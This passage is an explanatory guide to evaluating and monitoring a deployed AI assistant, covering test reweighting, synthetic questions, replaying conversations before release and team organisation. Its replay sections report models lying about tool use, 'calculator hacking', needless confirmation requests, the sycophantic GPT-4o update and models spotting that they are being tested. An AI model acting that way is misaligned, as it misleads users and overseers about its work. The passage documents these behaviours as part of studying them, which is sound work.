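The margin was ±1.8 points with the original weights and is ±3.1 with the new ones. The "other" questions account for two-thirds of the variance. If the assistant also gets 70% of the 273 newly labelled ones right, adding them narrows the margin to ±2.0.

The company still needs weights after adding the questions. A plain average over all 1,273 would be 85.7%, which is close to the weighted score only because two errors happen to cancel. The enlarged set has too many billing questions, which are easy, and too many "other" questions, which are hard.

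*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a method that weights individual programming prompts rather than whole categories. It trains two neural networks to estimate how likely each prompt is under the old mix and under the new one, and uses the ratio as the weight. The method assumes that the model and the grading stay fixed, so the expected score depends only on the mix of prompts. The new cancellation policy breaks that assumption because it changes the grading.

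The company therefore has to correct the answer key as well. Suppose the policy changed the right answer to 50 of the 150 cancellation questions, and the assistant had been getting 45 of those 50 right. Those 45 replies are now wrong, so the assistant's accuracy on cancellations falls from 90% to 60%, and its overall score falls to 82.5%, with a margin of ±2.1 points.

Engineers should not use the new test questions to repair the assistant. If they copy some into its instructions as examples, the score on those questions will rise even if the assistant is no better at handling other customers. It is safer to split the labelled queries into a repair set and a test set at the start.

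### Writing synthetic questions

A language model can write thousands of test questions from a company's help pages in an afternoon without using anyone's private data, but they may not be questions customers would ask.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from a university faculty's documents with 322 real questions from a survey of 89 students. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. A typical synthetic question asked which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". Nearly half of the real questions couldn't be answered from any single page, because they needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. Every synthetic question was generated to have an answer, so the set couldn't test whether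 the chatbot would decline when it should.

The researchers then measured how often the chatbot's search found the right page among its top five results. Depending on the search method, it found the page for 82% to 90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the real questions that had a right page. Always returning the same five popular pages would have scored 54.5% on the real questions. The drop remained after the researchers controlled for question category, so a synthetic set with the right mix of categories can still give the wrong score.

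The synthetic questions also favoured the wrong design. A search method that matched both meaning and exact keywords scored highest on them, at 89.6%. On real questions, it did no better than the same software matching meaning alone, and it took 1.7 times as long. The real questions were shorter, so they contained fewer keywords to match. The survey may exaggerate this contrast, since students probably write less in a form than they would to a chatbot.

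Other comparisons had similar results. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that real search queries tended to be shorter than synthetic ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than human questions, which were often vague, except on one dataset where the human questions were also very specific. The size and direction of the bias depend on the data, so a team can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

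The support company could still use synthetic questions to cover a product that launches next week, since no customer has asked about it yet. Kucia and Gawlik recommend also collecting 50 to 100 real questions before release. Fifty would measure accuracy only to within about 14 points, but that is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one they found.

### Anchor sets, version numbers and bridging runs

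Updating an evaluation set makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose the company calls the original set version 1 and the corrected, reweighted set version 2. Engineers then repair the assistant, so it again answers 90% of cancellation queries correctly under the current policy. The table shows the assistant's scores before and after the repair. The anchor set here is the 950 questions that appear in both versions and whose right answers have not changed.

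| Assistant | Version 1 | Version 2 | Anchor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 90.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| After the repair | 85.5% | 85.5% | 90.0% |

On version 1, the repair looks like a loss of 4.5 points because the old key marks correct replies about the new policy as wrong. A manager who compared last month's 90.0% on version 1 with this month's 85.5% on version 2 would also think the assistant had got worse. Version 2 shows the real gain of 3.0 points, and the anchor set shows that the repair did no harm elsewhere. Every published score should therefore include the versions of the evaluation set, the assistant and the judge.

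A bridging run tests the same assistant on both versions of the set. The unrepaired assistant's scores differ by 7.5 points, entirely because the test changed. The company should run every assistant it still cares about on version 2 and start a new line on the graph. Adding 7.5 points to every later score would keep the old line unbroken, but it would give the repaired assistant 93.0% on the old scale, where it actually scores 85.5%.

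Educational testing has long dealt with the same problem. Its anchors, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains, are usually questions that appear on several forms of an exam, or people who sit more than one form. Examiners use them to place all the questions on one scale of difficulty. The simplest model of this kind, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

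P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An assistant with an ability of 2.2 gets 90% of questions with a difficulty of 0 right, and 70% of those with a difficulty of 1.35. If an upgrade raises its ability to 3.0, it gets 95% and 84% right. The upgrade adds 5 points on the easy questions and 14 on the hard ones, which is another reason you can't convert scores from one version of the evaluation set to the other by adding a fixed number of points.

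*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies such models to a production agent that keeps changing, using past results to choose a small, representative set of questions for later runs. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, adds new datasets to a benchmark by estimating the new questions' difficulty while holding the old difficulties fixed. The Rasch model assumes that one ability explains all the results. A policy change violates this assumption, because the repaired assistant improves only on 50 cancellation questions.

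The company has to remove a question from the anchor set when its right answer changes, and engineers should not develop prompts against the questions that remain. The set can be much smaller than 950 questions. With 300, the company would know the anchor score to within 3.4 points. As the traffic changes, the anchor score becomes a worse estimate of live accuracy, so it is useful only for comparing assistants.

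If a model judge grades the answers, the same judge has to grade both sides of the comparison. Li's "anchor set" is a fixed set of human-labelled outputs used to detect a change of judge, whereas the support company's anchor questions test the assistant.

The support company should also include plenty of ordinary replies when it checks a judge, because clear-cut examples can overstate how much the judge has changed. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of old and new judges, half of the 48 anchor proposals were deliberately clean or flawed. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals.

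### Keeping rare dangerous cases

An evaluation set that matches live traffic will usually leave out rare, dangerous queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 tries to get another customer's home address. The company receives ten such queries a day, but a random set of 1,273 would have an 88% chance of containing none. Even if the assistant revealed the address every time, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

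The company should keep a separate set of these cases, perhaps 200, with its own score and limit. If the assistant passes all 200, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant fails on no more than about 1.5% of such cases. That still allows about one disclosure a week, so a company that found this unacceptable would need more cases or a separate safeguard.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) makes a similar proposal. It distinguishes failures that can reasonably be given a price, such as a mistaken refund, from harms such as disclosing sensitive personal data. It sets a maximum probability for each harm of the second kind, and no gain elsewhere can compensate for exceeding it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise recommends publishing a score weighted by actual use alongside a targeted test of rare, serious failures.

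Abbas and colleagues propose testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh set that reflects recent shifts. They also suggest counting how often the new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as refusing a request the old version answered. This is an easy way to find cases worth reading, but it would miss the wrong refund promises, because the assistant answers both before and after the repair. They present the framework without experiments, so how well it works in practice is an open question.

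### Checking the new score against live traffic

The company can now compare the rebuilt set with a new random sample of live replies. Suppose it forgot to correct the cancellation answers, so the set gives an accuracy of 85.5% when the true figure is 82.5%. With 400 live labels, the margin of error on the difference is ±4.2 points, so the company will probably miss the mistake. It would need about 1,150 live labels just to reduce that margin to three points.

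Comparing the scores category by category works much better. With 100 labelled live cancellations, the company would measure an accuracy of about 60%, give or take 10 points, which is clearly below the 90% on the evaluation set.

The live sample has to be separate from the queries that went into the evaluation set. If the company added 400 labelled queries to the set and then checked the set against the same 400, the scores would agree partly because they came from the same data. The most detailed published example of a rebuilt evaluation set has a milder version of this problem.

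### How ProxyDrift rebuilds a set without reading conversations

Levit and colleagues describe how Microsoft's ProxyDrift turns the 21 labels recorded for each interaction with an AI assistant into a new evaluation set. The assistant has hundreds of millions of users, and the company's evaluation staff generally can't read their conversations.

A language model inside the protected environment assigns 17 of the labels, such as the user's intent, the tone and the expected length of the document. Ordinary code assigns the other four, including the query's language and length. If the model returns an invalid label, the system sends the model a description of the error and retries, up to ten times. Every day the system counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs.

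ProxyDrift then compares the live counts with the evaluation set's, one label at a time, using the Jensen–Shannon distance d. Because a raw distance is hard to interpret, it compares d with the distance one would expect by chance:

alignment = 1 − d / average d after shuffling

The system shuffles the evaluation set's proportions by randomly reassigning them among the label's possible values, 50,000 times. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and the system sets negative scores to 0. The distance between the support assistant's original evaluation mix and the live mix is 0.249, and the average distance over all possible shuffles is 0.344, so its alignment is 1 − 0.249 / 0.344 = 0.28.

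If an evaluation set contains equal numbers of every category, shuffling changes nothing, so the formula gives a score of 0 even if the live mix is almost equal too. The score is therefore least informative for labels whose values are about equally common in the evaluation set.

The overall score is a weighted average across labels. Experts rate each label's importance, and the system reduces the weight of labels that repeat information from others. If 90% of the information in a query's character count is already in its word count, the character count keeps 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of its weight.

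The next step is to draw new combinations of labels. A basic sampler picks each label separately, which can produce a legal document in a casual tone. ProxyDrift's sampler links the labels in a tree, joining those that depend most strongly on each other, and draws each label given the value of the one above it. Suppose 10% of the support company's queries are cancellations, 10% are angry, and half of the cancellations are angry. The basic sampler would make 1% of its queries angry cancellations, while the tree could reproduce the true 5%. If there are too few records to support a link, the sampler uses the overall proportions instead.

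A language model then writes a query for each combination. Microsoft generates new evaluation data this way every week.

### What the higher alignment score shows

Levit and colleagues tested the system on requests to create Excel files, using live traffic from a week in April 2026. The old evaluation set, which staff had assembled by hand over the product's lifetime, had an alignment score of 0.284. About 1,000 label combinations from ProxyDrift's sampler scored 0.917. When a model judge graded the assistant's work from 1 to 5, average accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the synthetic one, and average reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores.

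The old set's low score is good evidence that it no longer resembled the traffic, but the new set's high score is much weaker evidence that it does, because the sampler drew its labels from the same live counts that the alignment score compares against. Even the basic sampler, which ignores every relationship between labels, scored 0.897. Levit and colleagues attribute the new set's 0.020 advantage over that to the relationships that the tree preserves. But the score compares one label at a time, so it can't directly measure those relationships, and the difference may be due to chance.

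The researchers also calculated the score on the sampled labels, before a model turned them into queries, and other experiments suggest that this step loses some information. The researchers had a model write queries from 450 sets of labels and then classified those queries. The average distance between the original and recovered labels, where 0 means identical, was 0.282 at first and 0.158 after they improved their categories. Rarer emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, tended to come back as "neutral". The model that writes the queries also doesn't receive the four labels that ordinary code computes, so nothing directly makes the queries as long or as short as real ones.

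A test of whether the synthetic queries look natural gave mixed results. Given 100 human and 100 synthetic queries, a language model classified 54% correctly, which could easily be chance. It labelled nearly all of them human and recognised only 16% of the synthetic ones. When given a list of typical signs of synthetic queries, such as overly polished grammar, it classified 65% correctly. A classifier trained on thousands of examples would be a harder test.

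The fall in accuracy is therefore difficult to interpret. The old and new sets differ in both their mix of requests and who wrote them. The new queries might be harder because users ask for harder things, or because language models write more demanding queries than people do. Engineers may also have tuned the assistant to the old set over the years. Scoring a third set, with synthetic queries in the old set's proportions, would help separate these explanations, as would grading a few hundred real interactions inside the protected environment. Since Kucia and Gawlik's synthetic questions were easier than real ones, it isn't safe to assume that 3.71 is too low.

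The labels are also useful without synthetic queries. Microsoft compared them with users' ratings of answers about Excel files and found somewhat more complaints where the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but they were enough to prompt engineers to look for a fault, which they could confirm directly. The system had been dropping some of this information from the spreadsheets to save space. After the fix, it gave satisfactory answers in eight of 20 sampled cases that had drawn complaints, and its accuracy on public spreadsheet tests rose by 17 to 56 points, depending on the feature.

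### How OpenAI replays conversations before a release

Replaying real conversations avoids the problem of artificial questions. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation and published it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
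2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, and use its rate in the replies as a forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and left out business customers and conversations with attachments. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

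The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of those cases, the behaviour's real rate changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the existing tests in seven. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had passed every prompt, so the tests gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the existing tests in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

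OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But the same model graded both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it missed half of all lies in both, the forecasts would look just as accurate, so the agreement between them doesn't show that the rates are right.

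Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, and detecting this could change its behavior. When asked whether each conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies.

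| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

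Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed by at least half, beating the assumption of no change in eight of 11 such comparisons. Those cases matter most for a release. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed. A safety team could not have known that the forecast of 1.7 was one of the inaccurate ones.

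The history of the predictions is also a reason for some caution. The team registered its first forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April without having seen the outcomes. After seeing them, it found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. The simulation's advantage over the older safety tests shrank from eight of nine behaviours (p = 0.006) to six of nine (p = 0.047), and the team no longer treats it as a confirmed prediction. The team reported all of this itself, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

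To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The users' messages are the same, so any difference from its real rates must come from the replay. The team then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the previous release to isolate the effect of changed traffic. Most of the largest errors came from unfaithful replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

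This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay but can't stop users from changing. OpenAI suspects the main fault was that the replay ran on different software from the live system, and says it has since fixed this. Tools are still hard to replay, because a web search or an account lookup may give a different result a week later. For its internal coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that day and a database of past tool results. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this help. OpenAI had tuned the imitation against the same kind of test, so a different judge might spot it more often.

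The breakdown of errors comes from releases a few months apart that people used in similar ways. Changes in traffic would probably matter more after a major new feature. Usage also varied within each release. The rate of a typical behaviour changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

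The support company could replay last week's conversations with its repaired assistant, as long as it does so before it deletes the text after 30 days. The replay would have to use the account details as they were on the day of each conversation. In some conversations, the old assistant has already promised a refund, and the new assistant has to deal with that promise. The company should analyse these conversations separately, because they will become rare once the new version is live.

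### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

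*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked five OpenAI models by how often they showed each behaviour, first in replayed WildChat conversations and then in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. The replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations didn't do this. But for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old public chats are therefore reasonable for testing ordinary conversation but poor for testing agents.

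No amount of replay is likely to cover the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. This is why OpenAI keeps its targeted and adversarial tests, and why the support company keeps its 200 requests for other people's addresses.

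### A missing test for flattery

All these methods estimate what a team has decided to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

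The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that earned a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the positive results from its evaluations and user trial.

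The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, promised to expand the company's evaluations. The later account adds that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, and that behavioural problems could block a release even when other measurements looked good.

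Reweighting the old evaluations wouldn't have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. The trial with real users included realistic conversations, but it measured whether people liked the replies, and flattering replies score well on that measure. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model might have revealed the change, if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy or read them without looking for a particular problem.

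OpenAI's account doesn't include results from the new tests, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped the update. A company can check this by running a new test on both the faulty version and the one before it. If the scores are about the same, the test doesn't measure what users complained about. The support company could do this with its new cancellation questions. The old assistant should fail most of the questions whose answers changed with the policy. The company should keep some of those questions permanently, since a later update could bring the old refund promises back.

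## Dividing the work between monitoring and evaluation teams

In a small company, the same engineer may read the alarms and write the test questions. Larger companies often give these jobs to different people. Suppose the support company has a monitoring team, which watches the live system, and an evaluation team, which builds the tests and approves new versions of the assistant.

The monitoring team knows what customers asked yesterday, which software changed and which tools failed. It wants to catch faults early, and its managers judge it by how long faults last. The evaluation team knows what counts as a right answer and how earlier versions scored. It wants a stable test because every change makes old and new scores harder to compare. Its managers judge it by whether releases go out on time with scores people trust. Nobody's targets depend on the test score matching live accuracy, so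 a gap of 7.5 points between the two can persist while both teams do what their managers ask.

Missing skills and unclear responsibilities are common problems in monitoring, and few people work on them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from vendors and practitioners. Thirty sources reported these problems, and ten offered ways to help, mostly simpler dashboards and better documentation. By comparison, nine reported difficulty telling real drift from noise, and 18 offered ways to help with that. The difference may be partly because companies that sell drift detectors naturally write about drift detection. How to hand a problem from one team to another was still an open question in the review.

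### What has to pass between the teams

| What passes | Direction | Main cost | How the cost shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Both ways | Incompatible categories | Two error rates for the same replies |
| Reference data | Evaluation to monitoring | Waiting | Alarms use the baseline of an old release |
| Alarms | Monitoring to evaluation | False alarms to investigate | People stop reading them |
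| Samples of conversations | Monitoring to evaluation | Access approval | Reviewers are free but have nothing to label |
| Labels | Both ways | Duplicate labelling | Two teams pay for judgements on the same replies |
| New test versions | Evaluation to monitoring | Waiting | The dashboard and the release report disagree |

If the two teams define an error differently, they can miss a real fall in accuracy. Suppose 5% of the assistant's replies are true but leave out a step the customer needs. The evaluation team counts them as wrong and the monitoring team counts them as right, so live accuracy is 82.5% by the evaluation team's definition and 87.5% by the monitoring team's. If the monitoring team compares its 87.5% with the evaluation team's baseline of 90%, a fall of 7.5 points looks like one of 2.5, which is within the company's tolerance of three points and triggers no alarm.

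Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and ten of them described trouble agreeing on what an evaluation was for. One called a meeting to settle what her colleagues were measuring and found that they were talking about different things. The team settled on "groundedness", whether the company's documents support an answer, because people objected to it least. Groundedness would be a poor choice for the support assistant, because a promised refund based on the outdated policy page from June would count as grounded even though it is wrong.

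Reference data and live records often stay with the team that collected them. Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Only 11 of the organisations collected any telemetry. In those 11, the telemetry belonged to the product or operations team, and the people who built the model couldn't always see it. Four interviewees relied on colleagues to tell them when something looked wrong. The study predates the spread of language models, so the share of organisations with telemetry is probably higher now, but they still have to decide who may see it.

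False alarms burden the team that investigates them more than the team that sends them. Suppose the monitoring team's settings produce ten alarms a month, nine of them false, and the evaluation team spends six hours on each. The false ones take 54 hours, enough time to label almost 650 replies. The monitoring team doesn't spend those hours, but it gets the blame for a missed fault, so it has a strong incentive to keep its detectors sensitive.

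*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for models in production, in fields from banking to self-driving cars. Of the problems with data errors, the engineers most often discussed alarms that went off while the model was working well. One engineer estimated that 90% of alarms needed no immediate action. At another company, new engineers shadowed a colleague on call, because knowing which alarms to act on took experience.

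The expense of duplicate labelling is easier to estimate. If both teams label the same 400 replies, the company pays for 33 unnecessary hours. A deliberate overlap of 50 replies is worth the extra time, about four hours, because it shows whether the teams still apply the same definition. Without this check, labels can look interchangeable when they aren't. One of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees gave the same unclear specification to several labelling companies and got widely different labels back.

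Engineers can also end up using different versions of the same test. At one company in the study by Shankar and colleagues, every engineer working on a model had a slightly altered copy of the main evaluation notebook. Models passed different tests before release, which made later faults harder to trace, and the company began to standardise its evaluation scripts. Another company put all changes through a single queue. This slowed releases, but the engineer who described it preferred a delay to releasing a bad model.

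The table leaves out notice of changes, which takes almost no effort to send. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe. One recalled that developers hadn't told the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then caused errors that didn't stop the software but could have cost "close to millions of euros". The company added automatic alerts afterwards. This is one person's recollection of a near miss, but it closely resembles the invented cancellation policy example, in which the people who ended partial refunds work in neither team. With a week's notice, the evaluation team could have rewritten the 50 affected answers in an afternoon, and an engineer could have updated the assistant before the policy took effect.

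### How a slow approval delays the repair

Suppose instead that nobody sends a notice, each step starts only after the previous one ends, and the repair starts only after the new test is done. At 82.5% accuracy, the assistant gives 7,500 more wrong answers a day than at 90%.

| Step | Days | Extra wrong answers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 | 7,500 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 22,500 |
| Approval to read conversations | 10 | 75,000 |
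| Labelling | 5 | 37,500 |
| Rebuilding the test | 4 | 30,000 |
| Total | 23 | 172,500 |

Cutting the approval from ten days to two avoids 60,000 wrong answers. Halving the labelling time avoids fewer than 19,000 and requires twice as many reviewers. The evaluation team can also apply for access when the alarm sounds, so the approval runs alongside the diagnosis. With both changes, the process takes 13 days.

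These figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the repair restores the old accuracy of 90%. Correcting only the cancellation answers would recover 3,000 answers a day, or 24,000 over the eight days saved.

The repair may not have to wait for the whole chain, either. By the end of the fourth day the company knows the policy has changed, so an engineer can rewrite the assistant's instructions. Reviewers can then use the new policy to check its replies to the 150 cancellation questions already in the test, without reading anyone's conversations. But an evaluation team that blocks any release with a lower score would block the repair, because the old answer key marks the corrected replies as wrong.

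Slow approval can also lead to lost evidence. Suppose a subtler fault goes unnoticed for 20 days, and diagnosis and approval take another 13. The company deletes raw text after 30 days, so by then it has deleted every conversation from before the fault, and reviewers can no longer compare replies from before and after it.

Ten days is not an extreme assumption. One attendee at workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that months could pass before an organisation approved a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects. Their report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, lists this under administrative burden, one of several organisational barriers to monitoring. It draws on three workshops, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers. The organisers worked from notes and kept quotations anonymous,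 so the report is a good record of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show how many share each difficulty.

Sometimes no approval is possible. Shome and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose company stored none of its clients' data because it was too sensitive, so the company relied mainly on user feedback to detect problems. The less intrusive records described earlier, such as labels and counts, would at least let such a company detect a change in the mix of inputs.

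### When a bad result leads nowhere

Even a prompt, correct result is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about it. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds", which define how far a system may depart from its baseline before someone has to act. They also said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, who was responsible for fixing it, and who had the power to fix it.

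The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed four years earlier had the same difficulty. One said that alerting software was easy to build but that no one knew what values should trigger an alert. Someone with authority over the product has to choose those values, and both teams have to accept them.

Of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study, 17 struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements. One asked the developers what they would do if the groundedness score came out at 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would take the product offline. Others had clear scores but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. The division of labour is partly responsible for this second problem, because the people who run the system usually hold the records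 needed to tell these causes apart.

One practitioner's team listed the failures it wanted to prevent, turned each into a requirement and linked every test to one of them. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had missed and could start work on it. The support company could also give each requirement an owner, so that a failed test on current refund policy would go to whoever maintains the policy pages.

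### Complaints, changes and tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of its faults in August and September 2025 shows how much time a company can lose when it can't connect complaints, software changes and test results. The routing fault described earlier began on 5 August, and two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when the load-balancing change made the routing fault worse. Engineers didn't immediately connect the complaints to the change, because it was routine and they had no clear way of matching reports to recent changes. They deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began and six days after complaints jumped.

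Anthropic wrote that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Averages also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users got repeated bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The privacy limits mentioned earlier slowed the diagnosis by keeping engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic planned tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy, evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on production systems.

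The last of these would run the evaluation team's questions on the monitoring team's servers, which is a sensible way to catch faults that exist only there. It wasn't a complete solution, because in spring 2026 Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the faults in Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't describe how it divides this work among its staff, so the case isn't evidence against having two teams. A lesson that's easier for the support company to apply is to plot complaints on the same timeline as every release, configuration change and policy change.

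### One team, two teams or a platform

| Arrangement | For | Against | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint team | No handovers, one definition of error | The people who repair the assistant also write its test | One or two products |
| Two teams with a written agreement | Independent check on releases | Handovers take time, and someone has to keep the agreement current | High stakes, or teams that already exist |
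| Central platform used by many teams | Shared records, labels and test versions | Expensive to build, and products define errors differently | Many similar products |

When one team handles both monitoring and evaluation, it can turn live failures into test cases very quickly. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers, and ten described routines for doing this. At one small company, three people reviewed the failed predictions once a week, and analysts then collected similar examples. Another company put subject experts and data scientists on the same team so that the experts wouldn't be labelling examples for people they didn't know.

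People on the same team may still not share what they know. One of the organisations Nahar and Lewis studied had a single team of eight, whose only data scientist still felt isolated. A joint team also has a conflict of interest, because members who have spent a month repairing cancellation replies may be lenient when they label the results.

The best argument for having two teams is independence. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, organisations with high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars created separate teams to keep the evaluation data up to date. Where teams work at a distance, Nahar and Lewis recommend a formal contract that states the quantity and quality of data expected. They were surprised by how few of the organisations they studied had anything in writing, even among those that had hired an outside company to supply the data.

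A central platform saves each team from building its own logging, sampling and labelling tools. Suppose a platform takes 2,000 hours to build and saves each product 100 hours a year. Ignoring maintenance, it would save as many hours as it took to build after 20 years with one product, or after two years with ten. The saving depends on products using compatible measures. An attendee at the NIST workshops said the organisation could not build easy monitoring features into a platform because each use calculated its metrics differently. The support company's refund errors and a translation tool's mistakes could share storage and access rules, but probably not a definition of error.

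None of these studies measured whether one arrangement finds or repairs faults sooner than another. Such evidence is scarce even for monitoring software. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented an approach or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live production. With a single assistant, the support company would probably do best with a joint team, provided someone outside the team labels the live sample. If it already has two teams, writing an agreement between them is much less work than reorganising them.

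### A draft agreement for the support company

The agreement should fit on a page or two, because people are unlikely to consult a longer one during an incident. It works alongside the trigger table, which already assigns the decisions to label, commission data or restrict the assistant.

1. A reply is wrong if it contradicts the policy in force when the assistant sent it, or if it omits a step the customer needs. The support quality lead settles disputes within one working day.
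2. Both teams use the same numbered list of query categories. Before changing it, they run the old and new labellers on the same stored queries.
3. With every release, the evaluation team sends the monitoring team the accuracy and number of test questions for each category. These become the new baseline.
4. Every alarm comes with the affected category, the estimated error rate and its margin, the likely start date, and a list of releases and policy changes from the previous 14 days. The evaluation team responds within one working day.
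5. Four named reviewers have standing permission to read up to 500 sampled conversations a week. The privacy officer inspects their access log every month and decides on larger requests within two working days.
6. The monitoring team draws the samples and records the sampling probabilities. It assigns each conversation permanently to the test, to repair work or to live checks.
7. Each month both teams label the same 50 replies. If they disagree on more than five, they rewrite the definition before labelling any more.
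8. The evaluation team publishes a new test version within four working days of receiving the labels, and runs the current assistant on both versions. Until then, the old score can't block a repair to answers that a policy change has made wrong.
9. Anyone who changes a customer policy tells both teams five working days before it takes effect.
10. Managers judge both teams by the gap between test score and live accuracy in each category, and by the number of days from alarm to repair.

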